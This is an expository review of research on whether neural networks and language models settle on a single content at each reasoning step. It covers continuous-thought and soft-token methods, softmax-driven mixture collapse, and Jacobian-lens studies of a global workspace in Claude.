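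Binding is also a problem in pictures with many objects. Campbell and colleagues reported in 2024 that vision-language models, which process images and text together, combined features incorrectly in crowded scenes. The superposition catastrophe would cause this kind of error when nothing reliably marks which object each feature belongs to. But a model can also make such errors because it never detected the features properly, so the errors alone do not identify the cause.

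Contents can also share an address when they appear one after another. Suppose a text gives a patient's blood pressure many times and a reader has to find the latest reading. Every reading has the address "blood pressure", and only position in the text distinguishes the latest one. Psychologists call interference from earlier, similar items proactive interference. Research in 2025 found a similar effect in language models, whose retrieval got worse as earlier values accumulated.

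A calculation shows how attention could produce this effect. Attention weights each position in proportion to the exponential of its score. Suppose the latest reading scores 3 points higher than each older one, which gives it about 20 times the weight of each. With five older readings, the latest gets 80% of the total weight. With 20, it gets 50%, and with 100, only 17%. To get 80% with 100 older readings, it would need a lead of about 6 points.

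Extra dimensions would help only if the network used them to distinguish the readings better, for example by marking each with its time. Deleting each reading when a new one arrives would also solve the problem, and this is closest to what a workspace with a single winner does. But the system could then no longer tell whether the patient's blood pressure was rising, as it could if it kept the readings and marked their times.

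## Does reasoning in several steps require each step to settle?

According to the clean-up argument, errors build up in a chain of reasoning unless the system restores each intermediate result to a clean content before using it again. Language models are a good test of this because they usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering a hard question, and each word they write becomes part of the input for the next one.

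### One token at a time

At every step, a language model turns its final vector into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Ordinary text generation then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and feeds its embedding, the vector that represents it at the input, into the first layer. If the model gives "left" 55% and "right" 45%, and "left" is drawn, the token itself does not record that "right" was nearly as likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the choice of token carries at most 17 bits, while the final vector has thousands of numbers.

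Some trace of "right" may remain, because attention lets later positions use the vectors the model computed at earlier ones. But information from the last layers can return to the first layers only through the chosen token.

Choosing a token resembles clean-up in that the next step always starts from a valid code, but clean-up moves to the nearest code, whereas a random draw picks the 45% candidate 45% of the time. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, is closer to clean-up. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared greedy decoding with random draws in three models, on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding. Greedy decoding was about as accurate as random draws for one model but 6 to 7 percentage points worse for the other two. This makes it unlikely that tokens help mainly by removing noise, although greedy text also tends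 to be repetitive, which may explain the difference.

A model can avoid choosing a single token by feeding its final vector back as the next input, or by feeding back an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities.

### Searching a graph with a blend

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) took the first approach in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Their method, Coconut, first trains the model on written chains of thought. It then replaces the written steps, starting from the earliest, with "continuous thoughts", which are final vectors that the model feeds back to itself.

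*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) explains why this could help with search. In the paper's search problem, a network receives a list of one-way arrows between nodes, a starting node and two possible destinations, exactly one of which can be reached from the start.

Suppose the arrows are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, E→G and H→K, the start is A, and the destinations are G and K. Each continuous thought is the sum of the vectors for all nodes reached so far, rescaled to length 1:

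| Thought | Nodes in the sum | Strength of each node |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A | 1 |
| First | A, B, C | 0.58 |
| Second | A, B, C, D, E | 0.45 |
| Third | A, B, C, D, E, G | 0.41 |

The network then compares the third thought with both destinations. The comparison gives 0.41 for G and 0 for K, so the network outputs G. A system that writes one node at a time has to choose between B and C first. If it chooses B, it reaches a dead end at D and has to go back.

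Zhu and colleagues construct a transformer that performs this search:

1. The first layer collects the start and end of each arrow in one place.
2. The second layer finds every arrow whose start is in the current thought and adds the node at its end.
3. A threshold then removes nodes with very low strength and makes the remaining ones equally strong.

They prove that two layers are enough for any such graph up to a fixed size, with the same weights for every graph, if the number of thoughts exceeds the graph's diameter. The diameter is the largest number of steps needed to get from one node to another. The proof assumes that all token embeddings are at right angles, so the network needs at least as many dimensions as its vocabulary has tokens. The prompt and thoughts together must also stay within a preset length.

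With the best known method, a transformer that has a fixed number of layers and writes its reasoning in tokens takes on the order of *n*² steps for a graph with *n* nodes. *Emergence of Frontier Superposition* (2026) calls this a lower bound, but Zhu and colleagues leave open whether fewer steps would be enough. The theorem therefore shows that blends are efficient for this problem but doesn't prove that tokens are inefficient.

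The threshold in the third step is a form of clean-up that makes each node either present or absent. It doesn't choose between nodes, so the thought is discrete but can contain several nodes at once. This is a counterexample to the claim that a long chain must carry one item at a time.

This result is weaker evidence against the claim that incompatible contents must settle. "A leads to B" and "A leads to C" are both true, so the thought contains a set of compatible facts. B and C conflict only when someone has to choose which one to go to. The embeddings are also orthogonal, so there is no crosstalk between them.

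### Do trained networks search this way?

Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer network from scratch on ProsQA, a set of questions such as "Is Rex a blicket or a gorple?" that require following links between invented categories. The network was almost always right with continuous thoughts, but about 75% right with written reasoning, where guessing would give 50%. A 12-layer network with written reasoning got 83% right.

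The thoughts pointed more towards nodes within reach than towards others, although the network had trained only on the correct path. They also became more selective. At the first step, arrows on the correct path received slightly more attention than the average arrow at the edge of the search (2.54 against 2.12). By the fourth step, they received almost four times as much as the average arrow there (2.23 against 0.61).

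In an example from Hao and colleagues, waiting before writing helped a model based on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. After one continuous thought, the model gave its highest probability, 0.33, to a category called "lempus". After two, it gave 0.87 to a category on a different branch. When the researchers made it start writing after one thought, it followed a path to the wrong place, but after two it solved the problem.

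However, Hao and colleagues' own controls show that continuous thoughts contributed little to accuracy on ProsQA. The controls used the same staged training but either omitted the thoughts or replaced them with pause tokens, which are identical placeholders that carry no intermediate result:

| Training | ProsQA | GSM8k (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| Written reasoning | 77.5% | 42.9% |
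| Continuous thoughts | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Staged training with pause tokens | 96.6% | 24.1% |
| Staged training with no thoughts | 95.5% | 21.6% |

Almost all of the improvement on ProsQA came from the staged training. On GSM8k, continuous thoughts scored 10 points higher than pause tokens, so they carried something useful, but written reasoning scored almost 9 points higher still. Each continuous thought in these mathematics problems may have held only one intermediate number, in which case it was not a blend.

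In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) fine-tuned four pretrained models with Coconut and tested the thoughts more directly by removing them. Accuracy on ProsQA fell by at most one point. In the model they examined step by step, the final answer already had the highest probability at the start. The model had apparently found a shortcut from the question to the answer and then copied the answer through its thoughts. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) cites other studies in which removing or disturbing continuous thoughts left most predictions unchanged.

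Networks that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained from scratch did depend on their thoughts, which gave most of the probability to the correct next node but a substantial share to competing nodes. When the researchers removed the thoughts from a two-layer network, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%. That is far below what guessing between the two answers would achieve, so removing the thoughts probably also made the network less able to produce either answer, and the drop exaggerates how much information the thoughts carried.

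Width mattered more than depth. Of two networks with about 15 million parameters each, the one with two layers and 768 dimensions reached 96.0%, while the one with 12 layers and 320 dimensions reached 72.4%. No network with 64 dimensions or fewer exceeded 68.3%. This makes sense if the thoughts are superpositions that need many dimensions. Zhu and colleagues' construction, for example, reserves three blocks of dimensions, each at least as large as the vocabulary, so the 40 tokens in this task would require more than 120 dimensions.

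### Mixing tokens without training

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, took the second approach and fed existing models weighted averages of the embeddings of a few of the most likely tokens, without further training. For QwQ-32B, a language model trained to reason in writing, average accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 83.8% to 86.3%, and correct answers used 11.6% fewer tokens. Two other models gained 1.7 and 1.1 points. On coding, all three gained less than one point.

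Zhang and colleagues justify the method with an approximation. Ideally, the system would work out the answer for each possible token and average the answers. Soft Thinking instead averages the tokens and works out one answer. The two procedures agree only if the model responds linearly. Suppose it answers "yes" after "left" and "no" after "right", and the mixture is 55% "left". A linear model would give "yes" a probability of 55%, but a model that follows the stronger token would give it 100%.

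The reported gains are also hard to attribute to the mixtures. Zhang and colleagues added a rule called Cold Stop, which ends the reasoning when the model has been confident for many steps in a row. Without it, the model could repeat itself until it ran out of space. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, QwQ-32B scored 83.3% with the mixtures and the rule, 73.3% with the mixtures alone, and 76.9% with ordinary sampling, which had no such rule. Zhang and colleagues also reported results for their own method at its best settings.

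Wu and colleagues tested the plain method on two of the same models and a third, and all three did worse on average with mixtures than with sampled tokens. They used fixed settings and describe no Cold Stop rule, which may account for some of the difference.

Wu and colleagues tested what the models did with the mixtures by comparing predictions after three inputs: the full mixture, its strongest token alone and its second-strongest token alone. Across nearly a million reasoning steps, the predictions after the full mixture were almost identical to those after the strongest token and usually very different from those after the second-strongest. The researchers conclude that language models are "single-threaded", meaning they follow one line of reasoning at a time.

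Most mixtures seem to contain little besides the strongest token, which would by itself produce the same result in this comparison. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured the average entropy of QwQ-32B's mixtures at 0.18 nats, about that of a mixture with 95% one token and 5% another. Zhang and colleagues observed that during exact calculations the model puts nearly all the probability on one token anyway.

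Another test by Wu and colleagues avoids this problem. They found steps where two tokens led in different directions and gave them weights of 60% and 40%. They then used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to its intermediate layers, to see which words each layer favoured. In the first two or three layers, words from both continuations became more prominent. After that, the stronger continuation dominated and the weaker one faded. The network therefore settled within a single step, before any sampling. The logit lens could miss a second continuation that the network encoded in some other form, but any such continuation had little effect on the predictions.

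Wu and colleagues tried to restore variety by adding noise to the mixtures. Their more successful method adds random numbers from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithms of the token probabilities and then recalculates the weights. Average accuracy on the eight benchmarks, in per cent, was:

| Model | One sampled token | Plain mixture | Mixture with Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5 | 72.1 | 79.6 |
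| QwQ-32B | 82.4 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0 | 79.2 | 83.4 |

The noise makes each token the strongest with its original probability, so a 45% token is strongest 45% of the time. If the model follows the strongest token, this is ordinary sampling with some of the other tokens mixed in, which would explain why the scores are so close to those for sampled tokens. The remedy works mainly by making the model commit to a randomly chosen token again, and it provides little evidence that the model explores several paths at once. The remaining gain of 0.4 to 1.1 points could come from the other tokens in the mixture or from choosing noise settings that worked well.

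### Why mixtures collapse

Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, investigated the causes by putting mixtures into questions. For example, he asked the model the colour of a vector that was half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky". Preserving the proportions would give red 50%, green 25% and blue 25%. Averaged over six such triples and ten wordings, the answer was 99.5% red.

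He also compared trained models with untrained copies with the same design but random weights. For 1,000 mixtures of two words, he measured where the resulting vector lay between the vectors for the two pure words. A score of 1 means the model preserved the proportions of the mixture exactly, and 0 means it switched abruptly from one word to the other at 50%.

| Model | Trained | Untrained copies |
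|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.16 | 0.57 |

The design of the network causes some of the distortion, but training causes much more, especially in larger models. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found a similar trend in another language model, Pythia-1B, whose predictions after equal mixtures of random tokens became more certain as training progressed. That result is harder to interpret, because an untrained model is uncertain after any input, including a single token. Backour's score avoids this problem by comparing each mixture with its own components.

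Xiong and colleagues found that larger models were usually better at keeping several tasks going from one prompt, which seems to conflict with the effect of size here. But the examples in those prompts each had their own positions, which attention could use to keep them apart, whereas here all the words share one position.

Backour then shows that a mixture can collapse even if the network preserves it perfectly. The cause is the softmax, which turns the network's scores into probabilities. Taking a weighted average of two sets of scores before the softmax is equivalent to raising each probability to the power of its weight, multiplying the corresponding results, and rescaling, which is different from averaging the probabilities.

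Suppose a mixture contains two continuations, A and B, with weight *w* on A, and let *u* = 2*w* − 1. Then *u* is 0 for an equal mixture, 1 for pure A and −1 for pure B. If neither continuation has an overall advantage, the next value is

*u*<sub>next</sub> = tanh(*Lu*/2),

where *L* measures how differently the model predicts what comes next after A and after B. If each continuation favours its own successor over the other's by 7.4 to 1, *L* is 2. If the odds are 55 to 1, *L* is 4, and if they are 2.7 to 1, *L* is 1. The weight on A then develops as follows:

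| Step | *L* = 4, starting at 55% | *L* = 1, starting at 70% | *L* = 1, starting at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 69% | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 82% | 52% | 48% |
| 4 | 93% | 51% | 49% |
| 5 | 97% | 51% | 49% |

When *L* is above 2, a small lead grows until one continuation dominates. When *L* is below 2, both continuations remain, but the system loses the information about which one was ahead. Backour followed two models for 50 steps and found that *L* was mostly above 2, so small leads grew.

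This resembles ignition, because the loop amplifies whichever content leads. The rival shrinks because the weights must add up to 100%. But no new evidence for A arrives during these steps, so a system that represented its uncertainty correctly would stay at 55%. The collapse shows that these models settle, but not that settling improves their reasoning.

Making the softmax less sharp would reduce *L*, but if *L* falls below 2, the weights even out instead. Backour proves that preserving a mixture of *K* contents can require at least *K* − 1 separate context-dependent corrections. Coconut avoids the problem by bypassing the softmax between thoughts.

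### Discrete messages between modules

The same question arises for networks built from several modules. Machine-learning researchers tried making the messages between modules discrete, as in *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication* (2021), before they tried soft tokens. A common method is to replace each vector a module sends with the nearest one in a codebook, which is a fixed list of vectors.

A codebook removes small errors, as in the clean-up argument, and also ensures that the receiving module never gets an unfamiliar vector. If a network with a codebook copes better with new situations, either effect could be responsible. To separate them, researchers could train the receiver on noisy vectors, so that continuous messages are familiar too, and check whether the codebook still helps.

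Discrete messages can also carry many contents. A codebook with 512 entries allows 512 messages. If the system divides each vector into eight parts and chooses an entry for each part separately, it can send 512<sup>8</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>, messages. Each part could describe a different object.

*Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace* (2025) applies the modular approach to an explicit workspace. Its network learns to solve a task by passing information from one operation to the next. To see when such a chain would need to settle, suppose that one module adds 1 to a number and that the workspace has a separate unit for each number. If the workspace contains a blend of 60% "4" and 40% "7", the module can shift all the activity up by one unit. The result is still a blend, with 60% "5" and 40% "8".

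Suppose the task is to keep adding 1 until the number reaches 8 and then send the result to speech. After one step, the "8" should go to speech and the "5" back to the adding module. The controller has to choose one route, keep track of both contents separately, or send the whole blend to a place that is wrong for one of them.

### Noise, familiarity and the need to commit

If discrete steps help because they remove noise, their advantage should grow with the length of the chain and with the noise in each step. It should also persist in networks that have learned from blends. None of these experiments varied the noise separately, so this explanation is largely untested.

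Familiarity with discrete tokens explains more of the results. Pretrained models distort mixtures more than untrained copies do, and networks trained with continuous thoughts from the start use them more. *SofT-GRPO* (2025), which trains models by reinforcement learning on mixtures with Gumbel noise, also links degraded and repetitive reasoning to unfamiliar mixtures.

But familiarity cannot be the whole explanation, because untrained copies also distort mixtures to some extent, and softmax feedback can destroy a mixture in any model that uses it. Prior training on tokens also does not always prevent superposition. A small network that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained first on written reasoning and then on continuous thoughts still represented several candidates at once. The pretrained models that did not use their continuous thoughts may have learned a shortcut that made using a blend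 unnecessary.

A real need to commit to one content at each step would remain even in a network that had learned from blends, had little noise and did not use softmax feedback. This need should appear when different contents require different next steps. They don't in graph search, because the network follows all the outgoing arrows from every node. In written reasoning, the next step often depends on the content, since the sentence that should follow "assume *x* is even" differs from the one that should follow "assume *x* is odd".

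Researchers could test whether each step must settle by training the same network on two versions of a task. In one, each step applies the same operation to every content, while in the other, the operation depends on the content. If blends of contents fail only in the second version, the system needs to settle on one content before choosing an operation, but it could still carry several contents through all the steps before that.

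## Do language models settle on one content?

Wu and colleagues saw the weaker half of a token mixture fade within a few layers, but the logit lens they used often gives meaningless readings in early layers. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, published a method for reading earlier layers more reliably. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they use it to argue that Claude has something like a global workspace. They also test how many contents this workspace holds and whether the contents compete.

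### The Jacobian lens

At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector known as the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it, and the model predicts the next token from its final value. The logit lens works as if all layers used the same code. They don't, so Gurnee and colleagues first translate the earlier vector into the code of the final layer. Their Jacobian lens works like this:

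1. Take a text and calculate how a small change in the residual stream at one layer and position would change the final residual stream at that position and at every later one. These effects form a matrix, the Jacobian.
2. Average these matrices over the positions in 1,000 texts, which gives one matrix for each layer.
3. To read a vector, multiply it by its layer's matrix and apply the model's prediction step. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary.

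Averaging separates a general disposition to say a word from effects specific to one text. Suppose the same small change raises the score of "orange" by 3, 2 and 4 points in three texts, and changes the score of "Tuesday" by 6, −5 and −1. In the first text it raises "Tuesday" more, but on average it raises "orange" by 3 points and leaves "Tuesday" unchanged.

The lens therefore finds words the model is disposed to say at some point, not just the next word. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

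Each token has its own direction in the residual stream. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough of these directions could produce almost any vector. The J-space contains only sums of a few directions, usually at most 25, with positive weights. This definition allows a superposition of several contents, so whether the J-space settles on one has to be tested experimentally.

Gurnee and colleagues sample 25 evenly spaced layers and relabel them from 0 to 100, so "layer 38" is 38% of the way through the network. In their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache number the same samples from 0 to 24, so their layers 9–13 are layers 38–54 on Gurnee and colleagues' scale, and their layers 18–22 are layers 75–92.

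The workspace runs from about layer 38 to layer 92 on the paper's scale. Its contents persist across neighbouring tokens and often differ from both the current word and the next one. Before layer 38 the lens mostly gives noise, and after layer 92 its readings turn into predictions of the next token. The researchers point out that the early noise may be a fault of the lens, since the first layers are furthest from the layer it translates into.

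### Do many processes read the J-space?

A model may not use everything that a researcher can read from it, so Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether swapping one content for another changed the model's answer. To swap "spider" for "ant", they measured how strongly the residual stream pointed in each word's direction, exchanged the two values and left the rest of the vector unchanged. The model then answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 questions with a hidden step, swapping in a random alternative produced the answer that matched the alternative 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

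To test for broadcast, the researchers made one swap and asked the model several questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with numbers. The J-space therefore broadcasts some contents well. Small numbers may follow another route, or the model may encode them in directions that the lens doesn't detect.

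The network's weights also favour these contents. In the workspace layers, the blocks that process each position separately amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random directions. A small group of attention heads copies J-space contents between positions. When the researchers planted a concept in an earlier message and asked the model whether it detected one, it named the concept 54% of the time, compared with 9% when those heads were switched off.

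The researchers then removed most of the J-space by deleting the ten strongest contents at each position, except for words the model was about to output. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero. Performance hardly declined on multiple-choice questions and judgments of sentiment or grammar, but on translation, summaries and sonnets it fell well below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics declined much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the text then held what the J-space would otherwise have carried.

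Some processes don't need the J-space. While the model read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The network thus contained two incompatible contents, one in the J-space and one outside it, even though the J-space itself had settled on one. Similarly, some visual illusions change what people say about an object but not how they grip it.

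### A word halfway between two countries

The most direct test of whether a model settles on one content uses sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". Gurnee and colleagues filled the blank with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, with weight α on country A and 1 − α on country B. They raised α from 0 to 1 for each of the 640 combinations of 16 country pairs and 40 sentences.

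At every layer, they measured how far the resulting vector lay along the line from the vector for pure B (0) to the vector for pure A (1). This measure doesn't depend on the Jacobian lens. In the early layers, it rises smoothly with α. From about layer 38, it stays near 0 until α reaches a threshold and then jumps to nearly 1.

They also looked at individual sentences at the most ambiguous value of α for each pair, where the average response favoured neither country:

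| Depth | Share in the J-space | Share in the rest of the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 |
| About halfway | Mostly near 0 or 1 | Often still near 0.5 |
| Middle of the workspace layers | Near 0 or 1 | Near 0 or 1, but less sharply |

The J-space settles on one content earlier and more completely than the rest of the vector does. Someone who thinks a global broadcast needs a single winning content would predict this when the candidates are incompatible.

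However, much of the settling happens before the workspace begins. The researchers measured how much α has to rise to move the share from 10% to 90%. The required rise falls steeply between about layers 21 and 42, and the workspace starts at layer 38. If the J-space is the workspace, it receives contents that are already much of the way to being settled. In Dehaene and Changeux's simulation of the brain, by contrast, the higher areas take part in the competition.

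The two candidates, France and China, also conflict only as answers to which word is at this position, since a sister can want to visit both countries. The experiment therefore resembles reading a smudged word. It gives good evidence that the model settles on which word it has read, but it doesn't test whether the model would also settle on one of two interpretations of a scene or one of two plans.

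The bimodal results add less than they seem to. In people, the same stimulus can produce either of two brain responses on different trials. A language model's layers perform the same calculation whenever they receive the same input, so the variation here comes from the sentences, each of which has its own threshold. Suppose these thresholds are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each transition is symmetrical. At the average threshold, the proportion of intermediate responses depends only on the width of the transition:

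| Rise in α that moves the share from 10% to 90% | Sentences with a share between 10% and 90% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 68% |
| 0.05 | 20% |

A sharp transition is therefore enough to produce two clusters, and the clusters are not separate evidence that the candidates compete.

### Ordinary causes of a sharp boundary

Sharp boundaries may be common in language models. Gurnee and colleagues cite work by Janiak and colleagues, who changed one input gradually into another and found that representations in the middle layers form stable regions with abrupt boundaries between them. This makes the result with countries more believable, but it also means the sharpness may be a general feature of how these networks process input and have little to do with a workspace.

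One ordinary cause is that small distortions build up over many layers. Suppose each layer multiplies the log-odds of the leading candidate by 1.5. A candidate that starts ahead by 55% to 45% then reaches 82% after five layers and more than 99.9% after ten.

Whether this counts as ignition is partly a matter of definition. In the brain, ignition depends on feedback, which a transformer lacks within a single step, but Dehaene and Naccache accept that successive layers might do what a feedback loop does over time. Constant amplification does not quite fit the data, because it would narrow the transition steadily from the first layer, whereas the transition narrowed mainly between layers 21 and 42. Those layers seem to contribute more to the narrowing than the layers around them.

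The sharp boundary could also arise because mixtures are unfamiliar input. In ordinary training, a model receives whole tokens, never a mixture of the tokens for "France" and "China". It learns to treat the two words differently but isn't trained to handle a mixture in any particular way, so the boundary could be a by-product of learning to tell tokens apart. This would fit Backour's comparison of trained and untrained models. Researchers could estimate how much of the sharpness comes from the network's design and how much from training by repeating the country experiment on an untrained copy and on a model trained with mixtures.

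When the share is near 0 or 1, the vector may still contain a weak trace of the losing content, such as B at a share of 0.95. It may also contain a signal at right angles to the line between A and B that marks the word as uncertain without affecting the share. A reader could pick up either signal if few other contents interfered with it.

Even if one content wins completely in the middle layers, the losing content remains in the network. The early layers at the same position still contain the mixture, and later tokens can access those layers through attention. Suppose the model has settled on France and the sentence continues with a visit to the Great Wall. If the model then switches to China, the losing content was still available outside the workspace, as defenders of a single winner say it can be. This would be a useful test of whether the model loses any information when it settles.

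### Many words or one category?

Gurnee and colleagues counted the contents of the J-space by adding J-lens directions, one at a time, to a reconstruction of the residual stream. They stopped when another direction improved the reconstruction less than a random one would. The count was typically about 25 in the workspace layers. Together, these directions explained at most 10% more of the vector's variance than random directions did, so most of what the residual stream carries lies outside the J-space. By the crosstalk calculation, the medium has ample room for 25 contents, so the count doesn't suggest that it is full.

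To find out how many separate ideas the 25 directions represent, the researchers gave the model lists of 80 words. At each comma, they counted the list words that ranked among the lens's top 25 tokens:

| List | Words present |
|---|---|
| Unrelated words | About six across the workspace layers, one or two in a single layer |
| Words from one category | Nearly all 80 across the workspace layers, including words not yet read |
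| Four blocks from different categories | Mostly the current category, with the previous one gone within a few words |

After the model had read only "shark", its J-space already contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". It had not read those words, so they can't have been stored from the text. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model represents the category through its members, which is a good reason not to treat each active direction as a separate content. The count of nearly 80 also pools the top 25 words from each of 14 sampled layers, so no single layer can contribute more than 25.

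The low count for unrelated words looks more like a limit, but nobody had asked the model to remember them. Attention lets a model look back at any earlier word, so it has little need to carry the whole list forward. Someone holding a shopping list may likewise be thinking only of the last item or two they read. A better test of capacity would use a question whose answer depends on many of the words at once, and count how many of them enter the J-space.

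Counting by rank also creates competition between words, even if there is none in the model. If "shark" has a score of 5 and 25 colour words then appear with scores of 6, "shark" drops out of the top 25 even though its score hasn't changed. Gurnee and colleagues found similar patterns with other cut-offs, but any cut-off based on rank has this effect. Comparing the strengths of the words would show whether new contents weaken old ones.

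Some readings contain candidates that cannot all be right. When the model silently counted the characters in a 40-character line, the lens showed "forty" together with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". The model may have been unsure, or the directions for similar numbers may overlap so much that "forty" raises the readings for its neighbours. Averaging lengths also does little harm, so the argument for a single winner is weaker here than with two routes around a tree.

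In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They compared ten candidate answers in each of 14 categories. The candidates' order in the J-space typically matched the order of their output probabilities well, and more closely in later layers. Losing candidates therefore still differed in strength, in line with how likely the model was to name them. This is hard to reconcile with a broadcast in which a content is either present or absent, although the last workspace layers may already be preparing the answer.

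Compatible contents can also share the J-space, with different ones ranking first at different layers. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the ranks of 21, 42 and 49 rose together through the early workspace layers. Then 21 ranked first around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. A researcher who recorded only the top token at each layer would see one content at a time and miss the earlier rise of 42 and 49.

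### Holding two things in mind

The list experiments did not require the model to keep anything in mind. In a further experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked it to concentrate on two things while copying a fixed sentence. These were either two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, or a concept and a calculation, such as citrus fruits and 3² − 2. Among the tokens where one was in the lens's top ten, they measured how often the other was too. For comparison, they estimated how often this would happen by chance, using prompts that gave each instruction on its own.

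| Held together | Other one also present | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 46% | 53% |
| A concept and a computed answer | 9% | 29% |

The two concepts had little effect on each other. For example, at the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", words for citrus fruits alternated with words for farm animals in the ranking. The concept and the answer mostly appeared at different tokens, with the fruit at "ook" and the answer at "on". Adding a concept also reduced the share of trials in which the answer ranked near the top of the lens anywhere in the response, from 95% to 72%.

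This result counts against a limit of one item in the J-space, because two unrelated concepts can occupy it at the same position. It fits the third view better. Keeping two concepts active requires no further processing, whereas a sum takes several steps, and tasks interfere when they share routes. However, a calculation may also fill the top ten with number words, which would push fruit words down the ranking without weakening them. The measure cannot distinguish this from real exclusion.

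The experiment also raises the question of how large the workspace is. Each token position has its own residual stream. If each stream is a separate workspace, the model handles the concept at "ook" and then the answer at "on". But later positions can read both through attention. If all positions together form one workspace, both contents are available at once, even though they never share a vector. A brain doesn't keep a complete copy of each earlier moment that it can look up, so the theory's claims about "one content at a time" do not transfer directly to language models.

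### A single state of mind?

Dehaene and Naccache read these findings as support for a workspace with few contents. The count of 25 was far above the three or four items people usually hold in working memory, but the two already suspected that much of it was redundant. After seeing the list experiments, they concluded that the J-space contains only a few coherent ideas, which change abruptly with the topic.

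The list experiments support them on redundancy, but one or two ideas per layer, and about six in all, is still more than one. The J-lens also cannot settle whether several ideas form a single state. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, a reading with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model binds them together. To show that citrus fruits and farm animals belong to one state of mind, someone would have to find a relation between them in the model's activity, beyond the fact that the model was told to think about both.

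Dehaene and Naccache also wrote that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated", and proposed two ways to look for it. One is to show the same picture at different contrasts to a model that processes images. If ignition occurs, J-space contents should switch on at a threshold, while earlier layers respond in proportion to the contrast. At the threshold, responses should fall into two clusters. The other is to test whether two concepts interfere with each other when the model holds both at once.

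Dehaene and Naccache welcomed the later experiments with mixed countries and paired tasks. They describe the paired-task result as a moderate loss of performance on arithmetic. However, the drop from 95% to 72% was in how often the answer appeared in the J-space during the copying task, so it doesn't show how often the model would have given a wrong answer if asked. The mixed-country test also can't replace the contrast test. Its two weights always add up to 1, so strengthening one country weakens the other, and the test can't distinguish a threshold for entry from competition between the two. Researchers could test for a threshold alone by varying the contrast of a single picture. They could then show two pictures at full contrast to see whether both enter.

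Gurnee and colleagues observe some competition for the J-space but say it is unclear whether this resembles the brain's sharp, competitive ignition.

Other tests on Dehaene and Naccache's list are about conscious access in general. In one, a model has to learn that the first word of a sequence predicts the last, despite distracting words in between. Preliminary results suggest that removing the J-space impairs this learning only when other words separate the two.

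Gurnee and colleagues also gave the model 63 texts that implied something without naming it. For a text about a trip with croissants and the Louvre, they asked the model to name either the country or a different one. After they removed "France" from layers 38–54, the model could still name France, but it failed about five times as often when asked for a different country. Removing "France" from layers 75–92 made the model less likely to say France in both cases. This suggests that in the earlier layers, a content can be in the J-space as something to avoid, so broadcasting it does not make every process that reads it act on it. This weakens the worry that broadcasting two options would necessarily make the system attempt both.

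### Evidence from other models

If settling on one content is a general feature of language models, it should appear in models other than Claude. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, includes a contribution from Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind. Nanda replicated some of the original paper's findings on an open-weight model.

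*J-Space* (2026), a community article on the machine-learning site Hugging Face, reports a smaller trial with Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. After the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24 and body parts such as "legs" first from layer 25. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This supports the claim that the Jacobian lens detects hidden steps earlier, but a single prompt with an unambiguous answer provides no evidence about whether the model settles on one content.

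Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extend the lens to vision-language models. One part of the lens reads the image network, before the image is combined with the question, and the other reads the language network. Image tokens greatly outnumber text tokens, so Huang and Wang average the Jacobians separately for image, text and formatting tokens and give each group equal weight. Both parts give readings in the same vocabulary.

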